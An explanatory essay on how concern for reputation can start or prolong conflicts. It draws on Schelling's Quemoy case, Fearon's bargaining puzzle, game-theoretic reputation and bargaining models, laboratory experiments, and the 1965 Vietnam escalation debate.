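# Fighting for Reputation as a Cause of Unnecessary and Prolonged Conflict

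## What does it mean to fight for a reputation?

Fighting for reputation means accepting losses in a conflict to change what others will believe in later ones. A government, a gang or a person in an argument holds on to something of little value because others are watching and giving it up might invite another challenge. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) traces the idea to Thucydides, who counted honor among the three motives that made Athens keep its empire. Scholars developed the modern theory during the Cold War while trying to understand deterrence, the use of threats to keep an opponent from acting.

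The Cold War dispute over Quemoy, a small island off the coast of mainland China, illustrates most of the theory. When the Chinese Nationalists lost the civil war in 1949 and withdrew to Formosa (now usually called Taiwan), their troops held on to Quemoy. The United States later committed itself to defending Formosa, but its intentions about Quemoy remained ambiguous. The Communist government put pressure on the island in 1955 and again in 1958. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling judged that Washington had no real desire to run risks for Quemoy and might have preferred the Communists to take it back in 1949. Yet in 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, stated the official view that leaving the island under duress would do the United States too much harm. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, made retreat even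 harder by stationing many of his best troops there, where they would have had no choice but to fight.

The United States accepted a risk of war over Quemoy. It went further in 1975, when President Ford's administration responded aggressively after Cambodian forces seized an American container ship, the Mayaguez. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) cites this as a case of leaders making sacrifices to restore a reputation, in this case the one the United States had damaged in Vietnam.

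### The vocabulary, applied to Quemoy

Resolve is how much loss or risk a party will accept rather than give way on an issue. It depends on how much the party values the issue and how much fighting would hurt it, so a state can have very little resolve over one place and almost unlimited resolve over another. The United States presumably had little resolve over Quemoy itself.

A party's reputation for resolve is what others believe about its resolve because of its past behavior. Dafoe and colleagues point out that observers can disagree, so Chinese leaders might consider the United States firm while French leaders consider it unreliable. Credibility is narrower. It is how likely others think a party is to carry out a particular threat or promise, such as the American threat to defend Quemoy if the Communists attacked. Credibility doesn't depend only on reputation. Chiang's best troops were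 stuck on Quemoy, which made an American rescue fairly believable whatever the United States had done in earlier crises. And a state with an excellent record of standing firm would still have trouble convincing anyone that it would start a nuclear war over fishing rights.

Face is the public image of strength or standing that a party would lose by visibly giving way. If the United States had persuaded the Nationalists to leave Quemoy when there was no crisis, it would have lost little face, because few people would have been watching. Dafoe and colleagues, drawing on Barry O'Neill's work, explain that a humiliation usually does much less damage when each observer sees it without knowing whether the others did.

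Honor is a claim to respect that a person or group feels bound to defend, whether or not defending it brings any benefit. A Nationalist officer who would have held Quemoy to the last man, even if no one would ever hear of it and it would affect no later dispute, was defending honor. Dulles, by contrast, reasoned only about what Beijing would conclude. Honor and reputation are hard to separate in practice, because most codes of honor also require a person to care about seeming honorable.

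Status is a party's rank in a hierarchy, as others recognize it. Observers expect a leading power to show resolve in more situations than they expect of a minor one, so the same retreat from the same island would have said more about the United States than about, say, Portugal. (States also fight for rank directly, which is a separate motive.)

An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers at home or abroad for making a public threat and then backing down. Once Dulles had publicly ruled out leaving under duress, voters and allies could hold that statement against him and President Eisenhower if they backed down. An audience cost is different from a loss of reputation. A leader who abandons an island without having promised to defend it incurs no audience cost, but may still teach an opponent that the country gives way.

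### Schelling's case and the critics' charge

Schelling asked what could make the United States' weaker promises believable. It had promised to defend a long list of places, many of which were not worth a war on their own, and the Soviet leaders could see this. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Frenchmen doubted that those troops would defend France.

Schelling thought the credibility of each American promise depended on the others. In his view, the Soviets could not see inside the American government, so they would use what it did in Berlin to predict what it would do elsewhere. If they could scare the Americans out of Berlin, they would have less reason to believe American threats anywhere else. For Schelling, the most important loss of face was a loss of Soviet belief that the United States would do in later disputes what it insisted it would do in this one.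 Pride had little to do with it. He thought this belief deterred the Soviets, and so was worth defending even in places that were not worth defending for their own sake.

He imagined the United States letting the Soviets take California, then attacking them in full force when they tried to take Texas. The Soviets could fairly complain of a breach of promise, since the Americans had as good as told them that Texas was available. He argued that deterrence abroad often means giving distant places some of the status that California has automatically.

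Schelling qualified the simple version of his account in two ways. He thought some places mattered more than others, and remarked that any American commitment to Hungary had apparently not amounted to much. He also thought that neither side fully controls which places count. Pakistan, for example, was linked to American credibility because the Soviets expected the Americans to care, the Americans knew this, and the Soviets knew that they knew. An ally can exploit such expectations to stake a country's reputation on a place the country did not choose, as Chiang did when he packed Quemoy with troops and left the United States to rescue him if the Communists attacked.

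Critics argue that if a retreat anywhere damages a government's credibility everywhere, the value of the thing in dispute hardly matters to the decision, and a government can talk itself into a large war over almost anything. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer concluded in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that leaders tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances of that crisis rather than to the adversary's character, so they learn little from it about the next crisis. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi or American leaders predicted what opponents would do from their record of backing down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who reject this view, say it implies that leaders who use force for long-term reputational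 benefits are tragically mistaken. Foreign Policy's *America Has an Unhealthy Obsession With Credibility* (2022) made a similar complaint for a popular audience, observing that sooner or later someone invokes credibility in any debate about American foreign policy, on trade as much as on Ukraine or Taiwan.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the critics looked for the effects of reputation too late. Past behavior should matter most before a crisis, when a government is deciding whom to challenge. By the time the crisis comes, the government's estimate of what its opponent cares about already reflects that behavior. Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister had drawn on British behavior from Suez to Rhodesia and wrongly concluded that Britain would not answer with force. Anyone who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no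 direct sign of that reasoning. More recent scholarship leans the same way. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Frank Harvey and John Mitton's *Fighting for Credibility* reports their central argument that reputations are worth fighting for under some conditions. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, see a step toward consensus that reputation matters, but add that nobody can yet fully explain how observers draw their conclusions.

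Schelling and his critics can both accept that Quemoy itself was not worth a war. They disagree about whether holding the island changes what anyone later believes, and by how much. Whether it is worth fighting for a reputation is therefore largely an empirical question.

### Why a costly war is a puzzle

Even a fight that benefits one side is hard to explain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argues that because war is destructive, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome the war produced. Powell (2006) describes what they are dividing as a pie that shrinks once the fighting starts, so there is usually some way to divide the larger, prewar pie that gives each side more than it will have afterwards.

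In Fearon's example, two parties can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, which is half of $100 minus the $20. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

In the general version, let the whole prize be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be each side's cost of war, measured in shares of the prize. A expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer a peaceful division to war whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a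 deal. The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling, that there is one true probability of victory, and that the parties can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since people can usually add side payments or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

One of Fearon's two main explanations for why states fight is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has a reason to lie about them. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would want to say this whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."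 To be believed, a state has to do something that a less resolved state would not want to copy, such as mobilizing troops or publicly staking its reputation. These actions can cause the war they were supposed to prevent.

His other answer is that the parties may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Reputation plausibly makes both problems worse. A state that expects more disputes has an extra reason to exaggerate its resolve now, and it may refuse a small concession because the other side cannot commit to making no further demands. There are detailed formal models of these effects in repeated disputes.

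### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

People who call a war unnecessary can mean quite different things, and arguments about reputation go wrong when they slide from one to another. Suppose that the disputed thing is worth $10 to a party, that fighting will secure it at a cost of $20, and that yielding will lose it. The fight might be unnecessary because:

- Its cost exceeds the value of the issue. That is true here, as $20 is more than $10.
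- Its cost exceeds the value of the issue plus the deterrence gained. If standing firm saves the party $15 in later challenges, the fight brings in $25 for $20 and is worth having. If it saves only $5, the fight is a loss.
- A settlement that both sides preferred was available. Even if fighting would net the party $5, a deal worth $6 to it, and worth more than war to its opponent, would have been better for everyone.

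Every fight for reputation in the strict sense is unnecessary if judged only by the issue in dispute, so showing this does little to settle whether the fight was worthwhile. Schelling would have conceded it about Quemoy. Critics claim that the deterrence gained is worth little or nothing, which is much harder to establish because it depends on counting challenges that never came. Fearon's puzzle is why the two sides missed a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting. A fight can deter enough challenges to be worthwhile for one side and still be unnecessary in this sense, partly because the deterrence one side gains is often influence the other loses, so the two together may gain nothing to offset the destruction.

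If a settlement counts as "available" whenever one exists on paper, nearly every war is unnecessary, because by Fearon's argument a better settlement exists before almost any war. On a stricter reading, a settlement is available only if the parties could have found and accepted it, given what each knew. Before the war of 1904, Japan repeatedly offered Russia compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar's government did not want a war in Asia, but it rejected the offers because it believed Japan would not dare attack. Here a settlement was close to being available in the stricter sense.

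Reputation can also rule out settlements that look available. In the $100 example, if compromising in public makes each party look weak and costs each of them $25 in later disputes, an even split is worth only $25 to each, less than the $30 from fighting. No other split helps, since compromise leaves them $50 in total and war leaves $60. If only one of them loses by compromising, the other can make up the difference out of its own share, so a deal is still possible.

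### Starting a fight and prolonging one

Concern for reputation can start a conflict or prolong one that began for another reason, and the two decisions call for different calculations. A party deciding whether to start fighting compares everything it expects to lose with what it would gain. A party deciding whether to continue can't recover the money and lives already lost, so it should weigh only further losses against what more fighting would achieve, including what observers would make of its stopping now. A war that was worth starting may therefore not be worth continuing to the end, and a party that was wrong to start one may still seem to have reputational reasons not to stop.

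Some evidence suggests that the motive works at both points. Dafoe and colleagues report a study by Dafoe and Caughey, who reasoned that leaders who care more about a reputation for resolve should use force more often once in a dispute, have longer and deadlier disputes, and win more often. They compared American presidents from the South, where they took a culture of honor to be stronger, with presidents from elsewhere, and found a pattern consistent with these predictions. The longer disputes were therefore not necessarily wasteful, although winning more often doesn't show that the gains outweighed the losses.

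The most quoted figure in this literature is about prolonging a war. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) recount that a 1965 Defense Department memo assigned 70 percent of the justification for remaining in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation.

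## How can rational parties fight over something not worth the fight?

Schelling argued for defending places like Quemoy on the grounds that fighting over something minor deters later challengers. This reasoning failed when economists first modeled it as a game. They later found that it works if the game includes a little uncertainty, but then very few fights occur. Long and wasteful fights appear once the challenger also has a reputation to protect.

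### One defender and a line of challengers

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Schelling's problem is more or less the same, with a great power in place of the chain store and a series of hostile governments in place of the competitors.

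In the lecture slides *Chain store paradox*, a challenger that stays out gets 0 and the defender gets *a*, which is above 1. If the challenger enters and the defender yields, the challenger gets *b*, which is between 0 and 1, and the defender gets 0. If the defender fights instead, the challenger gets *b* − 1, which is a loss, and the defender gets −1. Fighting early looks worthwhile because it leaves the defender only 1 worse off than yielding would, while scaring off a single later challenger gains it more than 1.

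Selten showed that fighting to build a reputation isn't worthwhile if everyone reasons perfectly and knows these payoffs. In the last town there are no later challengers to deter, so the defender yields, since 0 is better than −1. The last challenger knows this and enters whatever happened before. A fight in the second-to-last town therefore can't influence anyone, so the defender yields there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every challenger enters and the defender never fights. Selten found this implausible and thought that challengers who had watched several price wars would adjust their behavior.

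*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation and Reputation* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) resolved the paradox by dropping the assumption that everyone is certain what kind of defender they face. Suppose there is a small chance that the defender is tough and will always fight, perhaps because it has lower costs or just likes fighting. A flexible defender, with the ordinary payoffs, can then gain by imitating the tough one. Milgrom and Roberts argued that the reduced threat of entry elsewhere can make up for the losses from predatory pricing. They were responding to the view that the practice makes no sense because it loses money and is unlikely to drive the rival out.

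To find how large the chance of toughness must be to deter entry, we can start with the last challenger and set *b* to 0.5. If this challenger thinks the defender is tough with probability *p*, it gains *b* − *p* on average by entering, so it stays out when *p* is above 0.5.

Suppose the second-to-last challenger puts the chance that the defender is tough at 0.3. A flexible defender has some reason to fight this challenger, because a fight might deter the last one. But if flexible defenders always fought, the last challenger would learn nothing from a fight, so its estimate would stay at 0.3 and it would enter anyway. In equilibrium, where each party's strategy is the best reply to the other's, a flexible defender fights three times in seven, which is just rare enough for a fight to raise the last challenger's estimate to 0.5. Tough defenders always fight, so the second-to-last challenger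 faces a 0.6 chance of a fight overall. Its expected payoff from entering is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it stays out.

By the same calculation, this challenger would be indifferent if it put the chance of toughness at 0.25, or *b*<sup>2</sup>. In general, a challenger with *n* rounds left, counting its own, stays out if it puts that chance above *b*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *b* = 0.5 and ten rounds left, the threshold is slightly below 0.001, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender is tough is enough to keep the challenger out.

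If 100 challengers in a row all begin with that estimate, the first 91 stay out even though none of them has seen a fight. When the 92nd challenger's turn comes, only nine rounds are left and the threshold is almost 0.002, so it enters. From then on, a flexible defender sometimes fights at a loss to keep its reputation and sometimes yields. Once it yields, everybody knows that it is flexible.

A reputation on one side mostly prevents fights. The defender benefits from what others think it might do and rarely has to do it. This supports Schelling's reasoning about deterrence, but it makes the actual crises harder to explain. In the model, challengers lose nothing by staying out, because each acts only once and nobody draws conclusions from what it does. The Chinese government in 1958, however, had observers of its own.

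### When both sides have a reputation to lose

The simplest game with reputations on both sides is a war of attrition. Each party loses *c* for every day the contest lasts, and the first to give up forfeits a prize worth *v*. Let *R* be the reputational gap, meaning how much more a party's later dealings are worth to it if it has won this contest than if it has conceded.

Waiting one more day costs a party *c*. If its opponent gives up that day, the party is better off by *v* + *R* than if it had conceded. Let *h* be the opponent's daily chance of giving up. Waiting and conceding are equally good when *c* = *h*(*v* + *R*), so *h* = *c*/(*v* + *R*). In the symmetric equilibrium, both parties give up at this rate. If opponents gave up more often, everyone would prefer to wait, so nobody would give up. If they gave up less often, everyone would quit at once, and a party could then gain by holding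 on a moment longer. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of the field, uses the same balance between the cost of waiting and the chance of winning to derive how fast bargainers concede.

Since either party can end the contest, it lasts 1/(2*h*) days on average, which equals (*v* + *R*)/(2*c*). Each party bears a cost of *c* a day, so their joint cost averages *v* + *R*.

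If two parties fight over a prize worth 10 and each day of fighting costs each of them 1, then without reputations each has a 10 percent chance of giving up on any day. The contest lasts 5 days on average and costs the two of them 10 in total. With a reputational gap of 40, the daily chance falls to 2 percent, and the contest lasts 25 days and costs 50 on average, although the prize is still worth only 10. Single contests vary a lot. The parties together spend more than the prize is worth if a contest lasts more than 5 days, which happens in about 82 percent of contests with the reputational gap and 37 percent without it.

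Both parties are acting rationally. On day 30 each faces the same choice as on day 1, because it can't recover the 30 it has already spent. Another day still costs 1 and offers a 2 percent chance of gaining 50.

Suppose that winning improves a party's reputation by 20 and conceding damages it by 20. Each party's reputation is then 40 better if it wins than if it concedes, but the two changes cancel out, so the extra 40 the parties spend is wasted. Together they spend 50 on a prize worth 10, which leaves them 40 worse off than if there had been no dispute. Without reputations at stake, they would have spent 10 and broken even. If observers had been willing to treat the winner of a coin toss like the winner of a fight, a toss on the first day could have settled who got the prize and the better reputation without any spending.

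The result is less bleak if winning also impresses outsiders. If the winner gains 40 and the loser's reputation doesn't suffer, the two gain 50 in total and lose 50 by fighting. More generally, each party can expect the same outcome as if it had conceded at the start, so their joint loss depends on how much conceding hurts a reputation.

Concern for reputation can make a first fight look absurd without adding to the total destruction, because that fight may replace later ones. Suppose *R* is 40 because the same two parties will have four more disputes worth 10 each, and whichever of them concedes now will give way at once in all four. The first contest then destroys 50 in value and the later ones destroy nothing. If reputations did not carry over and the parties fought over each of the five issues separately, they would destroy 10 each time, which is also 50 in total. Either way, the 50 is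 wasted compared with a settlement.

Besides the symmetric equilibrium, there are others in which one party gives up immediately because both expect it to, and nothing in the game determines which party that is. In the war of attrition, a party can also end the contest only by giving up everything. In a real dispute the parties can usually offer a compromise, and the model doesn't explain why they would fight instead.

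### Bargaining with someone who may be obstinate

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, deal with both problems. In their model, two parties divide something worth 1 and can make offers as often as they like. Each has a small probability *z* of being an obstinate type, which always demands the same share, accepts that share or anything larger, and never accepts less. A flexible party wants as much as possible as soon as possible. Neither party knows which type the other is, and the two obstinate demands add up to more than 1. Both parties discount the future, so a share received next month is worth less to them than the same share today.

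A flexible party starts by making the same demand as the obstinate type. Any softer offer would reveal that it is flexible, which is almost as bad for it as giving in completely.

The reason goes back to an argument by the economist Roger Myerson. Suppose Anna has shown that she is flexible, while Boris may still be obstinate. Anna will hold out only as long as she thinks Boris is likely to soften soon. Each time he doesn't, she thinks it more likely that he is obstinate, and by some date she would give up and accept his terms. Shortly before that date, a flexible Boris would rather wait than soften. Anna knows this, so she has no reason to hold out through that last stretch and would give up before it. The same reasoning then applies to the stretch before, and so on back to the beginning. If the parties can make offers frequently, Anna gives way almost immediately.

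This supplies a missing part of the answer to Fearon's puzzle. Both parties may know that a deal in the middle would be better than a long standoff, yet neither may be willing to propose it. Whoever proposes it shows that they can be pushed, so the other's best reply is to refuse and wait for the rest.

What remains is a war of attrition. Say both parties demand the same share α and both discount at the rate *r*. A party that concedes gets 1 − α, so putting off the concession costs it *r*(1 − α) per month. If the opponent concedes first, the party gets α instead of 1 − α, a gain of 2α − 1. Each party must therefore concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and giving in:

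λ = *r*(1 − α)/(2α − 1)

Suppose each party demands 60 percent, discounts the future at 10 percent a month, and has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate. A party loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 by waiting a month to concede and gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by outlasting its opponent, so the concession rate is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 a month.

Only flexible parties concede, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. After *t* months without a concession, the probability that it is obstinate is *z* multiplied by *e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>. This probability starts at 5 percent, rises to 14 percent after five months and 37 percent after ten, and reaches 100 percent at −ln(*z*)/λ, which is just under 15 months here. A flexible party would have conceded by then, so if the standoff continues, both sides are obstinate and will never agree. This happens in one of every 400 cases.

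The two parties must become certain of each other's obstinacy at the same moment. If Boris became certain that Anna was obstinate while she was still unsure about him, a flexible Boris would concede immediately. Anna would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, but then Boris would be unwilling to wait that long. This requirement leaves only one equilibrium, whereas the ordinary war of attrition leaves open who gives up first.

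Most of these standoffs are far shorter than 15 months. Half end within two months and the average is about two and a half, though one in seven lasts more than five. A flexible party can expect 0.4 of the total value, compared with 0.5 from an even split at the start. Delay therefore destroys about a fifth of the value the parties are dividing.

The outcome changes if one party starts with a stronger reputation. If observers put the chance that Anna is obstinate at 10 percent and the chance that Boris is at 5 percent, they would become certain about her after 11.5 months and about him after 15. For both reputations to reach certainty at the same time, Boris has to give way at the very beginning with a probability of one half. A flexible Anna now expects 0.5 instead of 0.4, and Boris still expects 0.4. This shows why a party would want to enter a negotiation with a record of being impossible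 to deal with. It also fits the lesson from the chain store, since the parties waste the most time when their reputations are evenly matched.

### What if hardly anyone is obstinate?

Delay can persist in the case just worked through even if very few people or governments would really hold out forever. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinacy becomes vanishingly rare, but their result does not hold in that case.

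If each party can only demand 60 percent or concede, the concession rate doesn't depend on *z*, the chance of obstinacy. Cutting *z* from 5 percent to 0.1 percent leaves the rate at 0.2 a month but lengthens the longest possible standoff from 15 months to almost 35. The expected loss stays above 2α − 1, where α is the share each party demands, so it is always more than a fifth of the total here, however rare obstinacy becomes.

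Delay disappears because parties normally have a choice of what to demand, and a moderate demand wins. Suppose some obstinate people ask for 55 percent, so that Boris can imitate them while Anna still demands 60. Boris is now offering Anna 45 percent and she is offering him only 40. Anna loses more by waiting, because there is a better offer in front of her. To keep her indifferent, Boris has to concede at a rate of 0.3 a month, while Anna concedes at about 0.27. It sounds odd, but the faster rate helps Boris. Flexible people in his position drop out sooner, so if he is still there after six months, he looks more obstinate than Anna does. She has to make up for it by giving way at the outset with some probability, and that probability rises as obstinacy becomes rarer. The formulas in Fanning and Wolitzky give these values:

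| Chance that each party is obstinate | Chance that Anna gives way at once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 54% |
| 1 in a million | 78% |
| 1 in a billion | 90% |

Anna would do better to moderate her demand. If there are obstinate types with many different demands, two equally patient parties both ask for about half and agree almost at once. If one is less patient, it gets less. *Lecture 7* (Pei, 2023) lists what this result requires: the parties make frequent offers, obstinacy is rare and roughly equally likely on both sides, and obstinate types make a wide enough range of demands. Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears when only a few demands are possible, so long as no pair of them produces an exact tie in concession rates. Such a tie occurs when two equally patient parties can only demand 60 percent. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games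 with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) says that in the earlier model there is "usually almost no delay" when the probability of obstinacy is low enough.

The chance of obstinacy may have to be very small before nearly all disputes end immediately. When the two demands are close, as in the table, a one-in-a-million chance of obstinacy on each side still leaves more than a fifth of disputes without an immediate concession. Obstinacy is probably far more common than that in the conflicts people worry about. A government facing a revolutionary movement, or a leader who has staked a career on one demand, is unlikely to put the chance as low as one in a thousand. Abreu and Gul allow that the probability may not be tiny in many settings. So the main implication of the limit result is that long standoffs should occur between parties who each have serious grounds to suspect that the other will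 never give in.

### What people do in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in an experiment. Two bargainers named their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, they stayed fixed, and a clock ran until one side conceded. In some sessions, subjects could not tell whether their opponent was another person or a computer that held to a fixed demand. In the control sessions, the opponent was always a person.

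Subjects made the computer's demand more often when computers might be present. They seem to have understood that they could gain by passing for a bargainer that doesn't give in. Embrey and colleagues also found that some bargainers instead opened with a demand small enough to satisfy the computer. But aggressive demands were more common and conflicts lasted longer than the theory predicts. Fanning and Wolitzky note that many subjects also asked for an even split, whether or not that was the computer's demand.

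The experiment is good evidence that people imitate obstinacy but weaker evidence that they do so rationally, since the extra delay suggests that rational posturing accounts for only part of the waste. Some subjects may have been truly obstinate, for example because they thought a particular division was fair. An older experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, also suggests this. Pairs of subjects divided the chance of winning a prize. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always split the chance equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around either equal chances or a 75 percent chance for the subject with the smaller prize, which made their expected winnings equal. Some of these pairs never agreed. People apparently hold out most readily for a demand they can call fair, and these pairs had two such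 demands to disagree over.

None of these experiments had subjects carry a reputation from one dispute into the next, which fighting for reputation requires. Fanning and Wolitzky wrote that applying the models to records of real negotiations was still "a wide open area."

### Which assumptions carry the argument?

This argument depends on observers being unable to rule out that a party will never give in. Without that doubt, a party has no obstinate type to imitate, and Selten's paradox returns. Fanning and Wolitzky describe several explanations of where obstinate types come from. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi showed that obstinate bargainers can survive in an evolving population if sophisticated reasoning carries even a slight disadvantage. Deepal Basak assumed that some people regard any share below a certain level as worse than no deal, and found that the same war of attrition follows. Basak's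 assumption is close to honor as the previous section described it. If a few people really would hold Quemoy to the last man, others can gain by acting as if they would too.

The models also assume that an obstinate party does not choose its own demand. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) lets obstinate parties choose what to ask for, after which they cannot back down. Almost all of the sharp predictions then disappear. When obstinacy is rare, any feasible division between flexible parties is possible, and so is a delay of any length. Beliefs about a demand can now be self-fulfilling. If everyone thinks that only a flexible party would ask for 50 percent, nobody who wants to look firm will ask for it. Parties may then be unable to use the moderate demands that gave them an advantage in Abreu and Gul's model.

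Sanktjohanser thinks her version suits political leaders, because a leader usually knows whether retreating from a public demand would bring a ruinous audience cost at home, while foreign governments have to guess. She also discusses a model by Selçuk Özyurt in which either side can wait, concede or attack. In it, neither side concedes after some date, either because a party has proved obstinate or because the parties would now rather attack. Higher audience costs help a leader in that model only if the leader was already the stronger party, meaning the one on course to win the race to certainty.

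Whether posing as obstinate helps a bargainer also depends on the opponent's alternatives. In a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, each bargainer can walk away. Suppose both demand 60 percent, which leaves 40 for the other, and each can get 45 by leaving. A bargainer who convinces the opponent that it is obstinate makes the opponent leave. Neither side gains by posing, so they agree at once. In an experiment that Fanning and Wolitzky report, however, outside options made subjects imitate aggressive computer players less, but subjects took these options so often that bargaining became no more efficient.

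For states, the alternative to a bargain may be war, which is usually a poor one. In Fearon's $100 example, each side expects $30 from fighting. If one side insists on $60, the other does better to accept the remaining $40 than to fight. Posing as obstinate can therefore still work, as long as the demand doesn't exceed $70. The more destructive the war, the more a party can demand this way without provoking one.

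The costs of waiting may also change, and this can produce delay even when obstinacy is extremely rare. In a model by Jack Fanning, both sides know that an event such as an election will soon raise or lower the cost of holding out, but don't know for whom. Each makes a large demand and waits, hoping that the other will turn out to be the one in trouble. Compromises exist that both would prefer. But a party that proposes one gives its opponent something to fall back on, which makes it more attractive for the opponent to keep waiting and see. (Deadlines and mediators change these models as well.)

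The equilibrium calculations also require each side to anticipate correctly how often the other will concede, and people in a crisis can't do that with any precision. Alexander Wolitzky dropped this requirement and assumed only that the opponent responds sensibly to whatever it believes. A bargainer can then guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln *z*), where *z* is the chance that it is committed to its position. With a 5 percent chance, the share is about a quarter. To secure it, the bargainer first demands that quarter and then raises its demand to compensate for every delay. A tough posture therefore has some value even against an opponent who misreads it, though the guaranteed share is well below the 40 percent that a flexible party gets in the worked example.

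The war of attrition assumes a reputational gap *R* that comes from later disputes. This is the assumption most relevant to fighting for reputation, and Abreu and Gul didn't need it. In their model, a reputation for obstinacy helps a party in the current dispute and is worth nothing once there is a deal. If Mercer is right that observers learn little from a retreat, *R* is close to zero. But the parties choose how long to fight according to the *R* they expect. If two governments both believe the gap is 40 when it is really 0, they will still fight for 25 days on average and spend 50 on a prize worth 10, and the winner will gain no reputation.

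## Did concern for American credibility prolong the Vietnam War?

A draft plan from 1965 ranked protecting America's reputation first among its aims in Vietnam. France had given up its colony there in 1954, leaving a Communist North and a non-Communist South that the United States supported with money and advisers. By early 1965 the South was losing to the Viet Cong, Communist guerrillas whom the North supplied and directed. On March 24, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted the plan for Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. Hostos Community College reproduces it as *Proposed Course of Action re: Vietnam* (1965). McNaughton gave 70 percent of the weight among American aims to avoiding a humiliating defeat, which would hurt "our reputation as a guarantor." He gave 20 percent to keeping South Vietnam and its neighbors out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better, freer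 life for the South Vietnamese. He wrote that helping a friend was not one of the aims.

This is the source of the 70 percent figure that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite. It was one man's rough judgment in a first draft, and his ranking had recently changed. In January, according to TIME's *Pentagon Papers*, McNamara had approved a statement by McNaughton that the real goal was "to contain China." But many of McNaughton's colleagues shared the worry. The narrative in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online* says that "humiliation" or a similar phrase appears in countless memoranda from that spring and summer.

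McNaughton wanted the United States to come out of the war looking like a "good doctor," however badly things went in Southeast Asia. That meant having kept its promises, taken risks, "gotten bloodied" and hurt the enemy. A doctor's reputation can survive the death of a patient, so by this reasoning the fighting could achieve most of its purpose even if South Vietnam fell. He named the Communists, the South Vietnamese, America's allies and the American public as the audiences. He also listed ways to limit the damage from failure, such as publicizing why South Vietnam had been an impossible case, or using the next coup in Saigon as an excuse to leave. Still, he thought a negotiated exit at that point would almost certainly be humiliating, and he warned that American troops, once in, would be difficult to withdraw without admitting defeat.

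### The decision of July 1965

By July 1965, McNamara wanted about 175,000 troops in Vietnam that year and perhaps 100,000 more in 1966, according to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*. The main dissenter was George Ball, the under secretary of state. On July 1, in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (1965), he predicted that large casualties would start a "well-nigh irreversible process" in which the United States could not stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than achieving those objectives.

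President Lyndon Johnson heard both sides on July 21. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, he asked Ball whether other countries would call Uncle Sam a paper tiger, and whether breaking the word of three presidents would destroy American credibility. Ball replied that it would be worse if the mightiest power in the world could not defeat guerrillas, and he expected a long war to "disclose our weakness, not our strength."

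Johnson and Ball both argued from reputation, but Johnson worried that others would doubt American promises, while Ball worried that they would doubt American power. If the United States was going to lose anyway, a long fight might protect its reputation for keeping promises but damage its reputation for power. Much therefore depended on the chance of winning, and Johnson was privately gloomy about it. HKS Student Policy Review's *On the Anniversary of the Fall of Saigon* reports that shortly before the first ground troops landed, he told Senator Richard Russell, "There ain't no daylight in Vietnam."

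Most of the other officials at the meeting sided with McNamara. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that if the Communists learned that the United States would not pursue its commitments to the end, he didn't know where they would stop. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared withdrawal to Munich, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler in 1938.

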